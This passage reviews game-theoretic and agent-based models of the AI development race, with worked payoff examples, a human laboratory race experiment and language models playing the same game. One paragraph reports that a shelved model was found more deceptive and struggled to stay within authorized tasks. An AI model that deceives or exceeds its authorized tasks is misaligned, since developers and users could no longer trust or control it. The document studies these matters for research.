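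The AI Safety Camp team replies that being specific is different from being confident. The team says that putting numbers on its ideas made it less certain, because assumptions it hadn't noticed in conversation became uncomfortable once it had to calculate with them. It regards the causal diagram as the main product and the simulated curves mostly as a consistency check. Someone who disagrees with a curve can look for the link that produced it, which is much harder to do with an essay.

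This is a good defense of building models, and it applies to Sytsma's too. Its explicit ranges made it possible to work out how much of the 79% came from them. But the defense is stronger for people who build a model than for those who only see the results. A policymaker who moves a slider and watches a curve change hasn't gone through the modelers' months of doubt, and may never open the documentation. Publishing a sensitivity analysis next to the curves would convey some of that doubt.

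## Game-theoretic models of the race

In game-theoretic models of the AI race, each developer chooses for itself, usually between speed and safety. The rival blocs in Sytsma's model instead follow fixed equations, and GATE has only one decision-maker.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced the model that later work most often adapts or criticizes. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, which is a safe AI with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s.

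A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew their resources but not how hard AI was.) All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the AI that it might have built anyway is now more dangerous, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

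s = μ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if this is above 1.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s, where e is the level of enmity. The second team therefore lets the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses s = 0.1, and its AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

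In between is the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take more risks than strong ones. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, capability range and enmity | No capabilities known | Only its own known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
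| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. So does a larger μ, because cutting safety then gains a team less relative to differences in capability. Surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. With strong enmity, knowing everybody's capability is at least as dangerous as knowing only one's own. In the last row, where enmity is lower and the range of capabilities is smaller, knowing everybody's capability is the safer of the two.

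Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

### When the better team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. There are two states, and a state whose score is higher by k wins with probability

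1/(1 + exp(−m × k)).

The parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. A team with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 99% of the time at m = 10. Armstrong and colleagues' rule is the limit as m goes to infinity.

Two equally capable states with full enmity each win half the time, so a small cut ε in one state's safety level s lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The cut also raises its chance of winning by mε/4. Since winning is worth s, this adds smε/4 to its expected payoff. The two effects balance at s = 2/m. If the states know that they are equally capable, they choose complete safety at m = 2, 50% safety at m = 4 and almost none when m is very large.

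Public information therefore makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publicly known capabilities are riskier than privately known ones only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, the reduced competition outweighs the safety cuts, so openness helps. Whether governments should want AI developers to reveal their progress thus depends on m, the decisiveness of the race, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high for technologies that improve on existing ones, and low when developers must search among many ideas for one that works.

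They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's, because safety is then partly a public good and each state can rely on the other to provide it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait until they have learned to reduce a technology's risks. If enmity between the rivals is only moderate, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that a larger gap between the rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The result for high enmity is the opposite of the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a large known lead always makes the winner more careful.

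*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers pay for both safety and performance, and varies the price of computing power. When the developers are alike, a higher price makes the race safer only if performance grows faster than safety as developers use more computing power. Taxing or subsidizing chips could therefore either reduce or increase the danger.

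### Two countries, two games

RAND's model is simpler and closer to the way governments discuss the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks, and both choose at the same time.

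The first country to develop AGI gets a payoff of A (not the software level A), and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

A country whose rival stays at the baseline expects (A + B)/2 if it does the same, and (1 − x)A + xB − c if it accelerates. Accelerating is better if

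(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is a country's average gain from being more likely to come first. If the rival is accelerating, the country incurs c either way, so it gains by accelerating too whenever A is larger than B.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff at one risk cost below the threshold and one above it.

| Choices | c = 10 | c = 20 |
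|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 56 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |

At c = 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. At c = 20 it is a coordination game with two equilibria. Neither country accelerates if each expects the other to stay at the baseline, but both accelerate if each expects the other to accelerate.

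The two games call for different policies. At c = 10, proof that the rival is holding back doesn't help, because a country gains most by accelerating against a cautious rival. Governments would have to change the payoffs, for example with penalties or by sharing the benefits. If an agreement raised the second country's payoff from 20 to 60, the threshold would fall to 8 and restraint would become an equilibrium. At c = 20, the payoffs don't need to change, but each country lacks proof that the other is holding back.

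The payoffs in the table also determine how much proof each country needs that its rival will hold back. At c = 20, staying at the baseline gains 4 if the rival does the same and loses 16 if it doesn't, so a country should hold back only if it is at least 80% confident in its rival. In general, the required confidence is the threshold divided by c, which falls to 50% at c = 32 and 16% at c = 100. When c is below the threshold, the required confidence exceeds 100%, so no amount of trust is enough. Even a government that knows the risk is above the threshold therefore can't count on restraint.

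Mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium in this model because the cost c is assumed to be the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second country adds no risk by joining in. If each accelerating country instead added 20 to the cost, a country that joined a racing rival would gain 16 from the better odds but lose 20. Staying at the baseline would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no race. If the first country added 10 and the second added 20, each would want to do the opposite of the other, as in a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption of a fixed cost among those that could change the outcome. It is probably the most important one, because it determines whether a country has any reason to stay cautious when its rival doesn't.

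### Playing the game repeatedly

Countries can revise their choices, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game last for many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p and the countries receive an interim return, for example from selling less advanced AI. This return is C for each country if both stay at the baseline, D for each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

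If each country has to keep the same pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the earlier numbers, c = 10 and p = 0.9, the left side is about 0.67, so a country must earn at least 0.67 more per round by staying at the baseline than by accelerating alone. This condition is hard to meet because accelerating probably gives a country better products to sell.

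Cooperation is easier if countries can punish each other. In a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate forever. This sustains restraint if

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

If the interim returns are all equal, the condition is c > (1 − p) × 16. At c = 10, restraint is possible whenever p is above 0.375, even though the same payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma when the countries play only once. A country that cheats improves its odds for one round but risks an accelerated race in every later round.

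Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is possible for large enough p as long as C is greater than D. The reverse also holds. If mutual acceleration earns each country just one unit more per round than mutual restraint, then at p = 0.9 the left side of the condition falls from 10 to 1, below the 1.6 on the right, and the agreement fails. A longer race makes this worse because the lost income adds up over more rounds. In this model, p doesn't depend on what the countries do, so acceleration affects who develops AGI first but not when. The model therefore leaves out the time that restraint would give to safety research.

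*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the game of two AI firms with a deployment lag, does include that time. A safety threshold advances steadily, and disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above it. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, there are two cutoffs for the risk of racing:

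- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and a safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is an equilibrium and perpetual racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, a firm that slows down temporarily against a rival that always races earns only about 1.5% less than if it also raced. At a risk above 1, it earns more by slowing down. The leading firm's capability determines the risk, so the leader can reduce it somewhat by pausing alone, at least until the other firm catches up. RAND's game has no region where slowing down alone is better, because one racing country is enough to cause the full loss. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

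### More firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI is catastrophic. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Mergers can therefore sometimes improve welfare, as can entry by a cautious public developer.

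*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different result for an activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but further competitors make them less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can be equilibria. So whether a merger between AI companies makes the race safer depends on whether the danger grows gradually as resources move away from safety or comes from crossing an unknown threshold.

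Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race between N companies. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. An extra month of delay lowers the total risk, but a racing company accepts the delay only if the cumulative hazard falls by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 8.25% a month. A rule that bound every company would require only r, or 0.25%, because if all of them slow down together, none loses its chance at the prize.

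| Regime | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing companies | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan chose the values in the row for three companies rather than deriving them from the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ to produce that share. The other rows are what the same equations imply for other cases. Under the common rule, the companies would spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is close to a halt.

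The effect of adding companies also depends on how the model assigns risk. Gan's main version divides a fixed hazard among the companies, so as their number grows, each takes into account a smaller share of the harm it causes. If each company instead brings its own fixed hazard, more rivals can weaken its incentive to hurry, although the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

Gan finds that the contest for the prize explains about 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule when the contest is removed from the model first, but only about 39% when each company is first made to count all the harm from its own research. Companies race so hard because they want the prize and also ignore most of the risk they impose on others. Each of these multiplies the effect of the other, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the difference in risk between them.

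### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer on one side of the critical size and more dangerous on the other. A government would therefore need to know which side the industry was on to predict whether capping each company's computing power would make AGI safer.

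It may seem irrational to race for something with a negative value. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how it can happen. Two players can each deploy AGI first. With probability π it is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. (This π has nothing to do with Gan's.) Otherwise each player suffers a loss of D. Deployment costs the leader I. The expected payoffs are

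leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two payoffs. A player prefers to lead if V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

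For example, let I = 10, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 100. A player prefers to lead once V passes 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only when V is above 37.5. At V = 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both want to lead. If D rises to 1,000, the leader expects to lose 194 and the follower 200, so leading is still better by 6. The upper limit of the suicide region rises from 37.5 to 262.5.

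Tan's conclusion that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter the race holds only if a player is certain that the rival will deploy if the player waits. With even a small chance that the rival will also wait, a larger catastrophe makes waiting more attractive. Suppose that if the player waits, the rival deploys with probability z, and that everyone gets zero if nobody deploys. At V = 20 and D = 100, waiting loses 20z on average and deploying loses 14, so waiting is better if z is below 70%. At D = 1,000, waiting is better if z is below 97%.

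Tan defends the assumption by arguing that RAND's game describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. That may be accurate for the last days before a deployment, but it poorly describes the years before, when each side is still deciding how fast to go and can affect what the other expects. Tan acknowledges that reliable monitoring could restore the value of waiting while a rival is far from ready, though it might cause a last-minute rush once the rival gets close.

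Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race when players think they are safer than their rivals. If a player in the example believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, going first prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × D. At D = 100 that is 10, which cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the player wants to lead even if the prize is worth nothing. Tan notes that the heads of several leading AI companies have justified their participation this way.

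Tan proposes two remedies, liability and sharing the prize. In the example, giving the follower 40% of the prize would stop players from deploying before deployment was worthwhile for the two of them jointly. Making the leader pay a penalty of twice D, the cost of a global catastrophe, would also prevent this, but Tan concedes that no company or state could post that much collateral.

### One view of the payoffs, one mind per player

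In RAND's game, both countries know the numbers and agree on them, but real governments disagree about the risk. Suppose one country thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 20, and each knows the other's opinion. The first accelerates whatever the second does, so the second accelerates too, although it would have held back against a rival that shared its view. One optimistic country is enough to start a race, much as the most reckless player determines the outcome in Polborn's model. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on such estimates, so people who argue about that question are often disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

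Most of the models also treat a country or company as a single decision-maker. RAND's model assumes that governments guide their companies' choices, a strong assumption for the United States. Within a company, a safety team may want to delay a release that the sales team wants to bring forward. The company might handle this conflict with a fixed rule, such as a test that every AI model must pass, and such a rule doesn't respond to rivals' actions.

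Armstrong and colleagues subtract every unit of safety from a team's score, which assumes that safety always reduces performance. That assumption suits precautions such as a long evaluation, but some safety work also improves the product, because customers don't want an AI system that deceives them. Competition can encourage this kind of safety work.

The models also differ in how much arriving first matters. RAND's game has exactly one first mover, and in Tan's the follower gets almost nothing. In Gan's, a company that arrives a year before two tied rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. If arriving early counts for half as much, takeoff lasts 29.4 months instead of 18 and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

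Several of these games have more than one equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which one the players reach. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. RAND's one-round game can't represent this effect, because neither country sees the other's choice before making its own. If the race is really a coordination game, though, early moves and public promises could decide the outcome by changing what each side expects.

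### The conduct of AI companies in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. By November OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

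This is hard to reconcile with the harshest race models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, hostile teams that know they are nearly level take almost no precautions, and in Tan's model a player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. Defenders could fairly reply that these models describe the final step to AGI, not one of many product releases, but then ordinary releases can't confirm the models either.

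Models in which a short delay barely reduces a company's chance of winning fit OpenAI's behavior better. In Gan's model, arriving one month after two level rivals lowers a company's chance of winning the prize only from 33.3% to 31.7%. In RAND's repeated game, restraint is also possible while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. But a race model may be unnecessary, because OpenAI may simply have judged that a deceptive model would be a bad product, or followed its own rule without considering its rivals.

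A company that shelves a release can continue its research at the same pace and use the unreleased model internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats hidden capabilities of this kind as an obstacle to restraint. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore evidence that a leading company will give up some revenue or prestige for safety, but much weaker evidence that it would let a rival reach AGI first.

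*Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in September for slowing AI development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Their companies went on competing, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. At c = 10, each player gets 60 under a rule that binds everyone and 50 in a race, so each prefers the rule but accelerates until there is one. The coordination game at c = 20 also predicts this behavior if each player is less than 80% confident in the others. The leaders' conduct fits both games equally well, so governments can't use it to choose between the two opposite policies.

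Another reason their statements are weak evidence is that a player in RAND's game gains if its rival slows down, whatever the player itself plans to do. At c = 10, the rival's slowdown raises the player's payoff from 50 to 66 if the player accelerates, and from 34 to 60 if it doesn't. An executive who intends to cheat therefore has as good a reason to call for a general slowdown as one who intends to comply. Critics have also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. These incentives don't show that the leaders are insincere, only that insincere leaders would say much the same thing as sincere ones.

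We learn more from actions that require a sacrifice, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next, though that sacrifice is small. In Gan's model, when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary, so the model doesn't settle which response to expect.

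The most informative test would be how a company responds to proof that its rivals have slowed down. It would speed up in a prisoner's dilemma but slow down too in a coordination game. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, doesn't provide this test. According to Gan, it commits the companies to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop AI. The audits could still help. In Gan's model, making three racing companies devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, even though they respond by moving the rest of their computing power into capability research. If the companies also slowed down together, the chance would fall to 4.1%.

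## Agent-based and evolutionary models of many developers

The best-developed agent-based models of the AI race are evolutionary. The modeler simulates many developers that copy whoever is doing better and observes whether safe or unsafe strategies spread, rather than looking for a Nash equilibrium between a few calculating players.

### How a strategy spreads

Suppose there are 100 developers, and each either always takes safety precautions or never does. The simulation repeats these steps many thousands of times:

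1. Developers race each other in pairs, and the program works out each one's average payoff.
2. The program picks one developer at random, along with a second for it to compare itself with.
3. The first developer adopts the second's strategy with a probability that depends on how much more the second one earned.
4. Occasionally, a developer switches to a random strategy instead, so that no strategy disappears for good.

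The usual copying probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−(selection strength × payoff difference))).

Selection strength determines how much payoffs affect copying. When it is 1, a developer has about a 73% chance of copying a rival that earns 1 more and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 1 less. At zero, the chance is 50% whatever the payoffs, while at 10, a developer almost always copies a rival that earns 1 more. The model's result is the long-run average share of developers using each strategy.

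### Near and distant prizes

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the race model that later evolutionary work builds on. Two developers race to complete W steps. In each round, a developer that plays SAFE pays a cost c and advances one step, while one that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and advances s steps. They divide each round's market income b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they share if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. If its unsafe play is detected, a developer also loses its income for that round.

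In the main example, c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100. With a 60% risk of disaster and no detection, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Unsafe developers earn more against either kind of rival, so others copy them until everyone earns 31 instead of 51.

This happens over a wide range of risks. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if the risk is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. But copying favors safety only if safe developers also earn more than unsafe ones in a population divided equally between the two strategies, which requires a risk above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Below 33%, they think safety rules would do harm by slowing useful innovation. For five teams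 instead of two, the same method gives a higher upper threshold of about 94%, because one unsafe team is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize.

These thresholds depend on how the model treats time. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so they earn the same prize 1.5 times as fast. Averaging payoffs per round suits companies that start a new race as soon as one ends. If the race to advanced AI happens only once, total payoffs are a better measure. With totals, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above about 1%, and safe play spreads when the risk is above about 66%. With the same inputs, there is then almost no case for leaving low-risk races unregulated.

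Han and colleagues also include a reciprocal strategy, which starts safe and then repeats the rival's last move. This strategy makes little difference when the prize is near, because an unsafe rival gets half a step ahead in the first round, keeps that lead and takes the whole prize. Detection makes little difference either, because the loss of 2.4 in market income is small compared with the 150 or so a round that a developer expects from the prize. Even losing the market income of all later rounds doesn't change the result.

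When the prize is a million steps away, it is worth only 0.01 a round, so market income dominates and reciprocity works. If nobody detects unsafe play, the always-safe strategy spreads only when the risk of disaster is above 64%, but the reciprocal strategy spreads when it is above 25%. Part of this advantage comes from the payoff formulas' questionable assumption that a reciprocator facing an unsafe rival runs no risk of disaster, although it plays unsafe in every round but the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the reciprocal strategy's threshold would be 50%.

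Two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones in this distant race if the risk is below 50%. When the risk is between 25% and 50%, safety therefore spreads even though developers would earn more without it, and Han and colleagues conclude that governments may need to encourage risk-taking. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They get similar results when the developers share the harm from a disaster. Neither version counts harm to the public, so the recommendation doesn't apply to AI that could injure people outside the race.

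### Unequal networks

In this basic model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on networks, where they race against and copy only their neighbors. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe.

On a square grid of 1,024 developers with four neighbors each, the results barely changed. On networks of 1,000 developers where most had few links and a few hubs had very many, unsafe play became much less common in the near-prize dilemma zone. The conflict between individual and collective interests shrank but didn't disappear, and it shrank most when a developer's neighbors tended to be linked to each other.

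Hubs matter because they take part in more races and their payoffs are added up. With the payoffs in the table, a safe hub with 40 neighbors, half of them safe, earns 20 × 51 + 20 × 0.6 = 1,032. An unsafe developer with four safe neighbors earns 61 per race, or 244 in total. It copies the hub because the hub's total is higher, even though the hub earns only about 26 per race. Neighbors also copy an unsafe hub, but this reduces its income. A hub that all 40 neighbors have copied earns about 1,230 if it is unsafe and 2,040 if it is safe.

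When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbors, the benefit of unequal networks almost disappeared. That benefit therefore depends on whether companies copy the rivals with the highest total profit or those with the highest average profit per contest. An AI company has one research budget however many rivals it faces, so dividing the payoff seems at least as plausible as using the total.

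The grid simulates every developer separately and restricts who meets whom, yet it gives nearly the same answer as a model in which everyone meets everyone. In this comparison, averaging over actors causes errors only when a few actors have far more influence than the rest and influence grows with the number of contests. AI development is concentrated enough for such errors to be a concern.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some hubs permanently safe, as a regulator might. In the distant race, doing this to the largest hub, one developer out of 1,000, was usually enough to make the whole population safe, but it also suppressed unsafe play where such play was beneficial in the model. With a near prize, making the most connected tenth of developers safe reduced unsafe play but didn't end it. The researchers suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few influential companies.

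### An epidemic as a controlled test

The epidemic study by Rahmandad and Sterman remains the clearest controlled test of when it matters to model individuals. They tested a network with hubs, a population in which everyone meets everyone, a network of random links, a "small world" of mostly local links with a few long ones, and a ring on which people meet only their nearest neighbors.

Whether the equations were good enough depended on the question. The date they gave for the epidemic's peak was within the range of 95% of the individual runs in all ten conditions, but the size of the peak was within that range in six, and the total number of people infected in only three. Clustered networks slowed the disease because infected people kept meeting others who had already caught it. Variation between people made the epidemic start faster but infect fewer people in total, because those with the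 most contacts caught the disease early and so stopped spreading it early.

In the disease model, the results on the ring differed most from those of the equations, whereas the grid hardly changed the results of the AI race model. A disease has to travel along the links, so purely local contact slows it down. In the race model, modelers look at which strategy eventually wins, and on a grid every developer has the same number of races and the same influence. Modelers therefore have to check whether networks matter for each process and each outcome.

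Individual differences can also change a policy decision. On the network with hubs, measures to reduce contact prevented infection in 75% of the population if people were otherwise alike, but in 59% if they varied. A government that considered the measures worthwhile at 70% but not at 60% would need to know which kind of population it had.

But adding a feedback loop often mattered more than adding individuals. When Rahmandad and Sterman let contacts fall as cases rose, the share of people infected in the equation-based model fell from 98% to 19%. Uncertainty about the disease also mattered. Raising the number of people each case infects from three to six, a plausible range for smallpox, moved the peak from day 64 to day 36. For AI races, this suggests modeling how companies and regulators respond to an accident before simulating a thousand separate companies.

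### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a short version of the race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and included 338 in their main analysis. The average age was 28.5, and 44% were from South Africa.

Each participant represented a company and played one race against another participant. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 points more whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might then lose everything in a setback, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share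 of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. The table compares this with always choosing Unsafe and with the choices participants actually made. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports the predictions, which come from an evolutionary model of the same game with strong selection.

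| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe | Predicted Unsafe play | Observed Unsafe play after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 2% | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted less Unsafe play at 90% than at 60%. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The 10% group, which they added after seeing the first results, played Unsafe about a third of a standard deviation more often than either of the other groups. They had also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to play Unsafe more often, but risk-taking in that task did not predict Unsafe play.

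The more interesting findings come from unplanned analyses. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. The size of this effect is uncertain. In a second analysis that allows each pair its own typical level of Unsafe play, the corresponding coefficient falls from 0.64 to 0.28 and is no longer quite significant. But that analysis may understate the effect, because the experiment matched partners at random and some differences between pairs probably developed as partners responded to each other.

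Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the statistical support for this is narrower than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (p = 0.048). When players' first-round choices are left out of the analysis, the reduction is 21% and not significant. After a player had chosen Unsafe, a lead was estimated to slightly increase their odds of choosing it again. The evidence that people respond to their opponent's behavior is therefore stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Together, these variables explain little of the variation from one choice to the next.

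The experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play resulted from competition, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe also paid more in each round, so someone playing alone might have chosen it just as often. Testing this would require a group of participants without rivals.

The amount of Unsafe play is very weak evidence of how companies would behave. At 90% risk, the difference between mutual safety and constant Unsafe play was worth about £1 to each player, and players had two minutes for each decision. A company has far more at stake, more time and employees who may object, and its accidents can hurt people outside the race. Higher stakes could make decision-makers more careful or make winning more tempting. The tendency to answer a rival's behavior in kind is more likely to carry over to companies, since it also appears in many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.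 An experiment with small stakes can show that this tendency exists and doesn't require unusual greed or a taste for risk, but it can't show how strong the tendency would be in a company.

### Language models as players

Researchers can't run hundreds of races with the heads of AI companies, so some use language models as substitutes. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same game and compared 420 records of their play with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

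GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but people responded mostly to their opponent's last choice, whereas no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. The models also varied much less than people. A clustering program found eleven typical patterns of play, all of which occurred among people, while all of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two. A thousand copies of one language model may therefore behave more like a single actor than a population. This lack of variation is a serious problem for agent-based modeling, which is most useful when actors differ.

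Small changes in the instructions can have large effects. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it played Unsafe in 6% of rounds if the prompt described a cautious executive and in 63% if the prompt described a risk-taking one. The models may also misunderstand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Current frontier models would probably do much better, but a modeler should check this before interpreting their choices as strategy.

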